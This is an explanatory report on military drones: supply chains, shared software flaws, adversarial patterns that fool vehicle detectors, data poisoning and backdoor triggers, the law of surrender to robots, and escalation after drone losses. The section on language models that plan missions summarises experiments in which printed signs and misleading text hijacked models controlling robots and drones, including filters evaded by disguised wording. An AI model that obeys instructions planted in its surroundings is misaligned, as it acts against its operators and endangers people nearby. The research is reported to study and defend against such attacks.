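Ukraine's suppliers face the same risk. In 2026 Russia said it had shot down a Portuguese Tekever AR3 reconnaissance drone over the Bryansk region and sent the largely intact aircraft to a military research institute. Mediafax's *Rusia susține că a capturat o dronă occidentală rară* notes that nobody has independently confirmed the claim.

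An opponent could also use captured or copied aircraft to confuse investigators about who launched an attack. Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026) reports that Lithuania warned of such a plot in August 2026, but does not report that an attack took place.

### How designs spread

Iran built drones that it said were based on the RQ-170, and Israel said an Iranian drone it shot down in 2018 was one of these copies. Copying a shape is easier than copying an engine, a radar-absorbing coating or encrypted software, so a similar shape doesn't show how much Iran learned.

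The most consequential transfer of drone technology happened by agreement. Russia could not build enough one-way attack drones early in its invasion of Ukraine and turned to Iran for help, Amy McAuliffe writes in Salon. Russia now builds the Iranian design under the name Geran and has added terminal guidance to some of the drones. Iran has also supplied drones to armed groups, including the Houthis in Yemen. The Islamic State group, which had no such sponsor, dropped small explosives from shop-bought quadcopters in Iraq and Syria.

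Autonomy could make this spread easier in one respect, because a working program can be copied for almost nothing. The V2U's recognition network is public and its Nvidia computer is a commercial product, so an armed group wouldn't need to capture a V2U to obtain either. It would still need suitable training images, reliable flight software, explosives, and people who can make them work together. A captured drone could supply some of these, and defectors or a state sponsor could supply more. None of the recovered drones described here shows that an armed group has fielded a weapon that selects its own targets.

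### Parts, updates and suppliers

More than half of the AI-related parts recovered from Russian drones came from American companies. CSIS identified 705 such parts, with US firms accounting for about 69% of the memory, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies supplied less than 9%. But most of the V2U drone's parts are Chinese, including its motor, satellite receiver, rangefinder and storage drive, according to UNITED24 Media. The two findings are compatible because the CSIS count covers many kinds of drone and leaves out parts such as motors.

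Export controls have not stopped foreign parts from reaching Russian drones. A jet-powered Geran-4 that Ukraine shot down in August 2026 contained nearly 100 foreign parts. Of the 12 with a readable production date, seven were made in 2026, including a microcontroller from early February. The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026) reports that two of the manufacturers said they had ended business with Russia, so the parts presumably arrived through intermediaries.

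A foreign supplier can stop deliveries, or someone can tamper with a part before it arrives. A force that buys through a chain of anonymous traders is more exposed to tampering, because it can't check who has handled the parts. No tampering has come to light in these drones. But the 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists "infiltration into the industrial supply chain" among the causes of unintended attacks, along with spoofing and software errors.

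An opponent can also attack through software updates, which pass from the developer to a depot or control station and then to the vehicles. A digital signature lets a vehicle reject an update that someone has altered on the way, but it gives no protection if an intruder changes the code before the developer signs it. Refusing updates leaves known flaws in place. A vehicle on a long mission without a link also keeps any known flaws until it returns, because it cannot receive updates.

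### When every vehicle has the same flaw

Suppose a fleet has 100 vehicles, and each has a 5% chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, the fleet loses five vehicles on average, and the chance of losing 20 or more is about one in ten million. Now suppose the 5% is the chance that an opponent has found a flaw in software that all 100 vehicles run. The average loss is still five, but the fleet loses every vehicle in one mission out of 20.

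The average therefore does not show the danger. A commander can plan for losing five vehicles by sending a few extra, but extra vehicles with the same software would fail too.

Opponents also have more reason to look for a flaw when many vehicles share it. Disabling a single drone would rarely justify a team's year-long search for a weakness, but disabling thousands would. The opponent can then keep the weakness in reserve until a decisive battle. Unlike jamming, which works only within the transmitter's range, the flaw is present wherever the vehicles go.

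An attack can spread from one machine to another. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described a weakness in the Bluetooth set-up of several walking robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The weakness gave an attacker full control of a robot, which could then infect others within radio range. These were commercial robots, but military land vehicles or boats that exchange software or commands directly could have the same problem.

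Armed forces share software for good reasons. CSIS's 2025 study of Ukraine describes standalone AI software that companies can fit to many kinds of vehicle, so each manufacturer doesn't have to write its own. Russia also reuses hardware. Litnarovych reports in *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* that a Geran-2 with added AI kept the standard model's flight controller and navigation system, so a weakness in those parts would probably affect both versions. Sharing also helps the defender, since one good test can find a flaw and one update can remove it from every vehicle that can still receive it.

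An army could limit the damage by dividing a fleet between two navigation programs from different developers. A flaw in one would disable half the vehicles, and conflicting position readings from neighbouring vehicles could give an early warning. The army would have to pay for two rounds of testing and train crews on both programs. It would also have to check for shared components, because two developers may use the same public code or the same model of computer. Russia's V2U and the Swedish ALMA test both used the Jetson Orin, so a flaw in that module could affect drones on opposing sides.

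## Can the AI on board be deceived?

Yes, and it can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive it. In experiments, printed patterns have made software miss vehicles, and written signs have changed what robots do. Most of these tests used short distances, photographs or toy cars, and many gave the attacker full knowledge of the software. They show that such attacks can work, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the attacks would work in war.

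### From pixels to a label

A recognition model receives an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each pixel. It multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes them through many more layers of similar arithmetic. Developers train the model on labelled images, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors.

The last layer produces a raw score z for each category. A common formula turns the raw scores into confidence scores that add up to 1:

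confidence in category i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Raw scores of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "tractor" become about 84%, 11% and 4%. The total is always 100%, so even a haystack is given percentages for these three classes, and one of them may be high. Detectors, such as the YOLOv5 network that Russia's V2U drone reportedly runs, also estimate where each object is and whether an object is there. The software then discards detections that score below a chosen threshold.

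A model learns whatever separates the categories in its training images, which may not be what a person would look for. If most of the tanks in those images stand in mud, mud can raise the score for "tank".

Many tiny changes can also add up. Suppose the tank score is a sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of plus or minus 0.05. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 1% of the brightness range, always in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. The confidence in "tank" drops from 84% to under 4%, although a person would hardly notice the change. Real networks are more complicated than one sum, but they share this weakness. An image or object made to cause such an error is called an adversarial example.

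### Failure without an opponent

Snow, smoke and new camouflage can make a vehicle look unlike anything in the training images. An infrared camera records heat instead of reflected light, so a truck that has just been driven looks different from the same truck after a night in the cold. A model trained only on daylight photographs has no examples of how the truck looks in infrared, warm or cold.

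Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured such a loss with a detector for cars seen from above. They edited test photographs to simulate snow, rain, fog and changes in brightness or season, but added nothing meant to fool the detector. Its score fell from 56% to 34% on a standard scale that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections.

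An armed force can estimate how often failures of this kind will occur by testing in the conditions it expects. Failures caused by deliberate deception are harder to estimate because the opponent looks for cases that the tests didn't cover. A 1% error rate on test images is therefore not a reliable guide to the error rate in use if an opponent can influence the images the model receives.

### Patterns on cars and umbrellas

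The most direct attack changes what reaches the sensor. The attacker only needs to place a pattern in the camera's view, but designing an effective one usually requires a copy of the model, perhaps from a captured drone. An algorithm then adjusts the pattern until the model's confidence drops.

Woo and Lee printed patterns of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, put them on the roofs of real cars and filmed from a building and a drone. Other researchers used miniatures. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, limited their patterns to colours that their printer could reproduce. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describe camouflage for the vehicle's surface. The results range from complete failure to complete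 success:

| Experiment | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee | Real cars outdoors, parked and moving, seen from about 40 and 60 m | Average confidence fell to 20–34% of its normal level |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Die-cast models, photographed indoors and on a driveway | 0 successes in 21 |
| *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* | A 1:18 scale model | 66–73% success, depending on the type of model attacked |
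| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* | A 3D-printed car in front of projected photographs | 100% success on a small number of images |

Only Woo and Lee tested moving full-size cars, and they did not report how many cars the detector missed. If the detector's confidence for a car is normally 0.9, it would average between 0.18 and 0.31 with a pattern on the car's roof. The software would still report the car only if the confidence met its detection threshold.

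Some of the effect comes from covering part of the car. When Woo and Lee added a random pattern to the roofs in their photographs, the detector's score fell from 56% to 20%, while the designed pattern lowered it to 6%. The designed pattern had more than twice the effect of the random one when measured by average confidence, which the researchers prefer. Shrestha and colleagues found that between half and nine-tenths of their success against detectors in simulation came from having any object of that size on the vehicle.

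The researchers' 21 failed attempts don't prove that printed patterns are harmless. If the true success rate were 13%, there would be a 5% chance of no successes in 21 attempts. They also had one success at a shorter distance, but excluded it because that distance was outside the range they had simulated.

Distance is a serious problem for the attacker. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre pattern is about 36 pixels wide and its fine detail disappears. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, with the camera pointing almost straight down, the attack succeeded against one model 69% of the time from heights of 19 to 30 metres, but 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded when the camera pointed more than 60 degrees away from the vertical.

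A deceptive pattern on a vehicle's roof might work only when the drone is within 30 metres, and at 20 metres per second the drone would hit the vehicle 1.5 seconds later. Ukrainian terminal guidance recognises its targets from much farther away, and attack drones often approach at a shallow angle, from which the roof is harder to see. The pattern would be more useful against a small drone hovering overhead.

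A pattern can also draw a drone closer. Some drones follow a person by keeping the box that their software draws around that person the same size in the image. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked such drones with a pattern printed on an umbrella, which makes the software draw the box around a small part of the umbrella. The software treats the smaller box as a person moving away, so it flies the drone closer. If the box shrinks to half its height, the drone halves its distance, and someone can then catch it with a net.

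When the attackers knew the tracking model, their best patterns brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, with both models tested. In these trials, a person carried the drone toward the umbrella for safety instead of letting it fly. Patterns designed for one model scored 54% against that model but 4% against others, on a measure that averages strict and loose definitions of success. A less effective pattern that resembled a standing person reached 13% on other models. Even so, Xie and colleagues captured or crashed commercial drones without inside knowledge of their software.

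Printed patterns can also fool a detector when the camera is moving. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a simple test filmed from a car driving toward a person at about 7 kilometres per hour. The detector found the person holding blank paper but missed the same person with a printed pattern. This was a single test, so it doesn't establish a success rate.

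### Attacks that begin in training

An attacker who can alter the training data can deceive the model without putting anything on the battlefield. This is called data poisoning, and it means putting false examples into the data, for instance through a public image collection or a contractor who labels images. Suppose a set of 100,000 images includes 2,000 of one type of air-defence vehicle, and an attacker relabels half of those as civilian trucks. Only 1% of the set is now false, so the model's overall accuracy may barely change, even though half the examples of that vehicle train it to give the wrong answer.

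An army could poison its own training data without any intruder. If it trains its model on battlefield video and its analysts label the opponent's dummy tanks as real, the next version will be more likely to mistake dummies for real tanks.

A model with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, behaves normally until a particular pattern appears. The attacker has to influence the model's training or replace the finished model, and then place the pattern in front of the camera. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment called TrojanRobot, in which researchers planted triggers in the models that control robot arms and then used physical patterns to make the robots misbehave. This is evidence that the attack can work on a machine, but an opponent would still have to get into a military developer's training process or supply chain.

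Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a trigger. If the trigger is a yellow triangle, a model can pass a million tests on images that don't contain one. Developers who start from a publicly available neural network, as the V2U's apparently did, also have to trust whoever trained and distributed their copy.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use dummy weapons and hide real ones under nets. Unlike an adversarial pattern, a good dummy looks like a weapon to people as well as software, and its builders don't need to know how the software works.

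With terminal guidance, the pilot who marks the target has a chance to notice that a dummy tank has no tracks in the snow behind it. When a drone selects its own targets, nobody has that chance, and the dummy has to fool only the software. Camouflage can cause the opposite error. The software may miss a vehicle under a net, while a pilot who suspects one is there can fly closer to check.

It is not publicly known how often dummies and nets defeat AI-guided drones. To work it out, analysts would need the number of attacks, the share that hit dummies, and whether a person or software chose each target. The armies that hold these records have reasons to keep them secret. An army whose dummies work does not want the opponent to retrain its models, and the attacking army may have counted the dummies as destroyed tanks. Without these records, video of a drone hitting a plywood launcher shows that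 a mistake was made, but not whether a person or software made it.

It is also unclear whether anyone uses adversarial patterns at the front. Ukraine has had the chance to design some, because investigators recovered unencrypted recognition software from a drone of the type that hit Zaporizhzhia, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

### Language models that plan the mission

A newer design uses large models trained on text and images to plan the mission as well as recognise objects. In the simplest arrangement, a vision-language model receives a camera image and a written order, then writes a plan for other software to carry out. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes a further step, the vision-language-action model, which turns video and a text instruction directly into commands for the robot. Developers make one by further training a vision-language model on recordings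 that match instructions with video and the robot's movements.

Scout AI, a US start-up, tested such a system in central California. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that someone entered a command, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) planned the mission. It sent parts of the plan to models of about 10 billion parameters on a land vehicle and drones. These smaller models sent commands to the software that drove and flew the machines. The land vehicle drove to a set point and released the drones. One drone then destroyed an empty truck with an explosive, and nobody intervened during the attack.

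Scout AI (2026) says in a press release that a demonstration in the same region used real hardware, with no scripted control or manual operation. A person still gave the order, but Jacobs does not say how precisely that person described the truck, so it is unclear whether the person or the software chose the target.

One successful attack is also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails nine times in ten could still succeed once. The truck's owners were not trying to deceive the drones either. Scout AI expects the system to need at least another year of development before it is ready for use. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, considers such experiments necessary but told reporters that it is hard to verify that the models behave reliably and securely.

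### When a sign becomes an order

A language model receives its orders as text and may also treat text in its surroundings as an order. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, warns that such instructions can arrive through any of the robot's sensors. If the model runs in a remote data centre, someone who intercepts the connection could also alter the sensor data sent to it or the commands it sends back. Researchers have found that people can override the safety limits built into language models.

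*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether signs could mislead a model commanding a small robot car with another vehicle in its way. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to proceed about 4% of the time. This rose to 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with one beside the route. In one case, the model's answer mentioned a possible collision but still included the command to proceed. InternVL, a smaller public model, gave the wrong command 42 to 54% of the time with a sign, but also 17% of the time without one.

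The same researchers simulated a drone that had to choose between a clear roof and a cluttered one for an emergency landing. It always chose the clear roof until they put a sign on the cluttered one, where it then landed in 92% of runs.

Samarakoon and colleagues found much lower rates. They photographed fruit, baskets and a printed note on a table, and asked three models where a robot arm should put the fruit. The notes succeeded 27% of the time with GPT-4o, 29% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. They succeeded more often when the order spelled out the sorting rule than when it was simple. The 5,670 trials are less evidence than they seem, because the researchers asked each model only 189 different questions, ten times each.

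The two experiments differ partly because Burbano and colleagues used a search algorithm to find effective words, colours and positions for their signs, while Samarakoon and colleagues used 20 fixed notes. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) put misleading text in front of a simulated robot, and the success rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the model and the wording. Models with 70 billion and about 4 billion parameters followed the text every time. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters never followed one wording but always followed the other two. The size of the models on Scout AI's vehicles is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond. Dorzhiev also tried spoken instructions, and the speech-to-text software made errors but preserved their meaning.

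None of these experiments involved a military system, and they used general-purpose models that newer versions have since surpassed. Newer models may resist deception better, but that needs testing because results vary so widely between models.

### What the defences cost

Comparing a camera with an infrared sensor or radar can expose some deceptive patterns, because ink on a vehicle's roof does not change the vehicle's heat or radar echo. A dummy with a heater and metal panels may still pass all three checks, and each sensor adds weight and cost to a drone that may be worth $500. The software also has to compare the readings. Dorzhiev fed false laser-rangefinder readings to a language model directing a simulated robot, and the model acted on them in every run. The attacker could already send messages inside the robot's software and could have driven it directly, so the result is mainly evidence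 that the model did not check its inputs.

Developers can use adversarial training, which adds deceptive examples with the correct labels to the training images. This helps most against the kinds of attack included in the training, and it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. An opponent who obtains the retrained model can search for a new pattern that deceives it.

Separate software can raise an alarm when an object's size or movement looks wrong. One such detector raised the alarm in 61% of tests with Xie and colleagues' basic umbrella pattern, but in only 3% after they redesigned the pattern to evade that detector. A second detector caught the redesigned pattern in 52% of tests, but it also raised the alarm in 66% of tests with a plain umbrella, so an operator could learn little from its warnings.

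Samarakoon and colleagues cut the success of their notes by 75 to 100% by telling the models to ignore text in the scene, and by 85 to 100% with a second check of the plan. Masking all text in the image stopped every attack, but it also hides road signs and mine warnings from the vehicle.

Dorzhiev's filter looked for suspicious phrases and sent doubtful cases to a second language model. It stopped all the known attacks, but 58 of 570 attempts with disguised wording got through. The second model never examined those 58 because the first stage had passed them as harmless. The filter blocked none of 20 ordinary commands, but a filter that wrongly blocks one in eight would still have about a 7% chance of the same result.

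The software can refer a case to an operator when its confidence is low. This does not catch mistakes made with high confidence. If a pattern pushes a car below the detection threshold, the software has no detection to refer. Reviewing cases also takes the operator's time, which is already short when several drones need reviews at once.

Without a link, the drone cannot refer a doubtful target to an operator, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do. If it attacks, an opponent can remove the safeguard of human review by jamming the link. If it holds off, an opponent can protect a tank by making it look unusual and jamming the link.

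## What happens when people confront a vehicle with no one aboard?

When a drone loses its link, its operator can no longer judge whether the soldier in front of it is trying to surrender. In nearly all the encounters on public record, though, a person was steering or supervising the machine. Russian soldiers have surrendered to such machines, while Iranian and Chinese forces have shot down or seized others. The owners have mostly responded with protests rather than force. Having no crew who could be killed or captured makes it easier for owners to show restraint, but also makes the machines more tempting targets.

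### The duty to accept a surrender

The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing or wounding an enemy who has laid down his arms and surrendered. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". As the Lieber Institute's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* explains, the duty to accept a surrender depends on certain conditions. A test that legal scholars have proposed asks three things:

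1. Has the person done something that clearly shows they no longer intend to fight?
2. Could the opposing force reasonably be expected to notice it in the circumstances?
3. Has the person submitted unconditionally to the captor?

The second condition matters most for unmanned vehicles. An artillery crew 20 kilometres away can't see a soldier's raised hand, so it does not break the rule by firing. A drone operator may be just as far away but have a live picture of the soldier's face, which gives the operator a duty the artillery crew does not have. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a booklet for Ukrainian forces, lists operators of unmanned systems among those who must know and follow humanitarian law.

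A quadcopter cannot search or guard a prisoner, but that does not give its operator the right to kill one. The protocol requires a force that cannot evacuate its prisoners to release them. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* notes that the protocol also prohibits ordering that there be no survivors.

### Could software recognise it?

Raised hands, a dropped rifle and a white cloth are familiar signals of surrender, but a camera can miss or distort them. An infrared image does not show that a cloth is white. A soldier with raised arms may be surrendering, shielding his head or trying to swat the drone away. Software can learn to detect raised arms, but it would also have to judge whether the soldier has a weapon within reach and whether the man beside him is still shooting.

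A simple rule, such as never attacking anyone with raised arms, would avoid much of this difficulty. A force might refuse to adopt it because soldiers could walk past the drone with their hands up and then resume fighting. But being fooled is less dangerous for a machine than for a soldier, who might be approaching a man with a hidden grenade.

The longer a weapon operates alone, the more important it is that its software can recognise surrender. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that a weapon unable to recognise surrender can still be ethical if its targets have only a short time to surrender between launch and impact. He expects weapons with a high degree of autonomy or a long flight to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably. By this reasoning, a weapon that guides itself for its final 15 seconds resembles an artillery shell in flight, but one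 that searches for targets for an hour does not.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies to critics who say that autonomous weapons cannot recognize surrender. It acknowledges "very real limitations" but considers modern autonomous weapons a step toward less brutal warfare. The critics' objection is weaker for a weapon that targets radars than for one that targets soldiers, but a radar's crew can still come out with their hands up, and a weapon that searches only for radio signals would not detect this.

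Human operators can fail too, especially when their orders discourage doubt. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that Ukraine has changed its drone training to treat fairly ambiguous targets as threats, and warns that this puts wounded soldiers and civilians at greater risk. A soldier too badly wounded to fight has the same protection as one who surrenders, but may be unable to raise his hands.

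If the link fails while a soldier is surrendering, the operator can no longer see him. An armed land vehicle can stop and hold its fire, although the soldier won't know whether anyone is still watching, and his own side may shoot at him. A flying drone that continues its attack may kill him. Since nobody could have seen him surrender, the operator may not have broken the law at that moment. Whoever decided before launch that the drone should continue if the link failed may then be responsible.

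### Surrenders to Ukrainian machines

A surrender to a drone was widely reported in 2022. Such surrenders then became common enough that Ukraine set up a programme, "I Want to Live", that uses drones to arrange them. Ukraine's armed forces also released video instructions, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*.

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade claimed the first capture of a Russian position and prisoners using only unmanned vehicles, in the Kharkiv region. According to the brigade's account in *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops using only drones* (Fratsyvir, 2025), FPV drones and land vehicles packed with explosives destroyed Russian bunkers. When another land vehicle approached, the remaining soldiers surrendered, and drones guided them out. *The war of the future* (ITC.ua) adds that the soldiers held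 up a cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender", which is visible in the video, and that infantry had twice failed to take the position.

The evidence is the brigade's own statement and video. The brigade did not say when the operation took place, and the video can't show whether Ukrainian soldiers were waiting outside the frame. The brigade's commander for ground robots, Mykola Zinkevych, later said that two Russians had surrendered, that the operator was kilometres from the front and that nobody had fired a shot. His claim that nobody fired makes sense only if explosions don't count as shots. B1 TV's *Războiul viitorului. Doi soldați ruși s-au predat unor roboți ucraineni*, which relays his interview with CNN, notes that his claim that the surrender was a historic first is hard to verify independently.

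Ukrainian infantry moved in once the Russians had surrendered, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*. "Only unmanned vehicles" therefore describes the assault and the surrender, but not the custody of the prisoners.

A second case, from January 2026, has clearer footage. SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026) describes how three Russian soldiers in white camouflage came out of a ruined building near Lyman and walked up to an armed land vehicle one by one with their hands raised. The footage came from the vehicle's maker, DevDroid. But its head of research, Oleg Fedorishin, says aerial drones supported the mission and thinks Ukrainian soldiers were probably nearby, though the army does not give DevDroid full details of its operations. Antena 3's *„Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre”. Rușii se predau pe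 capete* also reports his view that a robot suits this task because a fake surrender could destroy only "some metal".

Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* calls the January case probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted land vehicle, although the brigade had claimed the first such surrender six months earlier. Ukrainian officials say more than 100 Russians surrendered with the help of drones and robots that winter. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* reports that in several cases, operators kept the soldiers in view and directed them toward Ukrainian lines until troops could take custody of them.

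The largest claim dates from October 2026, when Kyiv said it had captured more than 250 Russians in an operation in Donbas. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that the Ukrainians dropped robots behind Russian lines and used "Trojan" armoured carriers filled with explosives. People controlled the robots remotely, according to *Ukraine-Krieg* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026). The total doesn't show how many Russians surrendered to a robot rather than to soldiers.

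These videos are good evidence that soldiers have surrendered in front of machines, but they can't reliably show how often this works, because Ukraine has little reason to publish a failed surrender. None of them shows software recognising a surrender by itself.

### Four confrontations in the air and at sea

In peacetime, a state that finds a foreign unmanned vehicle near its coast can ignore it, follow it, seize it or destroy it. The owner then has to decide how strongly to respond when only a machine is at stake.

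On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iran but called them off, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. Trump said the strikes would have killed about 150 people, which was not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, quotes him as saying "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

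The World's *Ladder Theory Part I* (2022) concludes that the absence of a crew kept the incident from starting a wider war. The evidence for that view is stronger here than in the other three cases, because the man who made the decision cited the lack of a crew as a reason. But he had first approved the strikes, so the loss of an uncrewed aircraft came close to causing Iranian deaths. The absence of a crew may also have influenced Iran. A commander of its Revolutionary Guard said that Iran had chosen not to fire on a crewed US patrol aircraft flying nearby.

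On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a US MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. According to the US military, they dumped fuel on it and one of the jets struck its propeller, so the operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, released video from the drone and kept flying over the Black Sea.

The lack of a crew probably helped keep this dispute small, but countries do not always retaliate when a crew is involved. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US EP-3 surveillance aircraft carrying 24 people. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. With people aboard, the collision became a longer and more serious crisis, but the United States still negotiated and neither government used force.

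In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up a US underwater glider in the South China Sea while an American survey ship was trying to recover it. The Americans demanded it back by radio and then through diplomats. China said it wanted to make sure an unidentified object did not endanger shipping, and returned the glider after five days. The absence of a crew is only one explanation for the mild American response. The glider was cheap and collected unclassified ocean data, and the survey ship could hardly have fought a warship for it.

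Iran seized US sail drones, which are small wind-driven surveillance craft, twice in 2022. In late August a Revolutionary Guard ship took one in tow in the Gulf. A US patrol ship and a helicopter followed, and the Iranians released the drone after about four hours. On 1 September an Iranian warship took two more aboard in the Red Sea and returned them the next day, after two US destroyers approached. The US Navy said cameras were missing. In both cases the United States did more than protest but used no force.

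Iran had also seized two small US Navy boats with ten sailors aboard in January 2016 and released them within a day. The United States did not attack then either. Both governments may have wanted to avoid a fight whether or not a crew was involved.

A closer comparison comes from 2015, when Turkey shot down two Russian aircraft a month apart. Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone in October. After Turkey shot down a jet in November, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, Lin-Greenberg writes. This fits the idea that shooting down a crewed aircraft is more likely to provoke retaliation, but the jet was also the second incident and a far more visible one.

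### Who keeps a look-out?

China and Iran both justified their seizures as protecting shipping. Whether or not they meant it, their stated concern relates to a real duty under Rule 5 of the 1972 international collision regulations, which requires every vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" at all times and to use every other suitable means to judge the risk of collision.

The look-out rule doesn't specify where the person keeping watch must be. Someone ashore with cameras, microphones and radar may be able to satisfy it, but only while the link works. If the link fails, the software has to detect a fishing boat, estimate its course and give way, and it is unsettled whether software alone can count as a proper look-out. Stopping doesn't fully solve the problem, because a drifting vessel is itself a hazard, as the collision off California in 2025 showed.

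Small craft are hard to see, and their own sensors have a limited view. Lights, a position signal and an operator who answers the radio would reduce the danger and give another navy less excuse to remove the craft. However, a vessel on a secret mission may not be able to use any of these.

### Wargames with and without a crew

Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a crew, so Lin-Greenberg simulated the same crisis with and without a crew. He randomly assigned 28 people with US military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional country of Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally. Four teams were told that the aircraft was an MQ-1 drone, while the other three were told that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

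| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Would send forces to the crash site | 1, but only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and a show of force. They joked about their loss, and one player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still wanted to respond because they thought doing nothing would invite more attacks.

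The sample was only seven teams, but if three of them would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. The teams that lost a crewed aircraft also had four deaths to consider, so the games alone cannot separate the effect of a crew from the effect of those deaths.

A survey of 158 US military officers varied whether an aircraft had a pilot and whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose stronger responses for a crewed aircraft than for a drone, even when the pilot survived.

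Both experiments tested only Americans with military experience, who do not have to answer to voters, and recorded only the first response to a single loss. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if an opponent keeps destroying drones, especially when the owner has few of them.

A wargame that RAND, a US research organisation, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) shows how repeated losses might play out. The United States, Japan and South Korea faced China in a future where all of them had autonomous forces. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, summarises the main moves:

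1. On advice from its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point.
2. The blockade failed, and China moved to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
3. Japan and the United States sent unmanned aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot them down.
4. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
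5. China attacked their fleets with missiles, and the fleets withdrew.

Lin-Greenberg's drone teams showed restraint, but in a wargame described in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the conflict escalated. Several attacks on empty machines killed no one but led to a deadly attack. "It was a different game after that," recalls Yuna Wong, the lead researcher. She says the machines had escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage.

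RAND's game had no comparison group, so it can't show that autonomy caused the escalation, and other players might have chosen differently. It does suggest that the risk of escalation depends on who makes the decisions as well as who is aboard. RAND considered escalation least likely where people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely where machines decide and people are in the line of fire. Lin-Greenberg's drones fit the first arrangement, so his results give reason to expect restraint after the loss of a remotely piloted aircraft, but not necessarily after an autonomous system has started a confrontation.

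### More incidents, each less dangerous

If a government has less reason to retaliate when it loses a machine, it also has less reason to keep its machines out of danger. It may fly drones closer to an opponent, and the opponent may be more willing to shoot them down. Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another of his wargames were more willing to attack a rival's drones when they did not expect retaliation. In a talk on his book, covered in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he said the likely result was more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

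Whether that is safer overall depends on the numbers. If n incidents happen in a year and each has a probability p of escalating, the chance of at least one escalation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

assuming that the incidents are independent. Suppose that crewed aircraft are involved in two incidents a year, each with a 10% risk. The yearly chance of escalation is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Now suppose that drones replace them, and that the risk per incident falls to 4% but the number of incidents rises to ten. The yearly chance is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Each incident is less than half as dangerous, yet the year is more dangerous.

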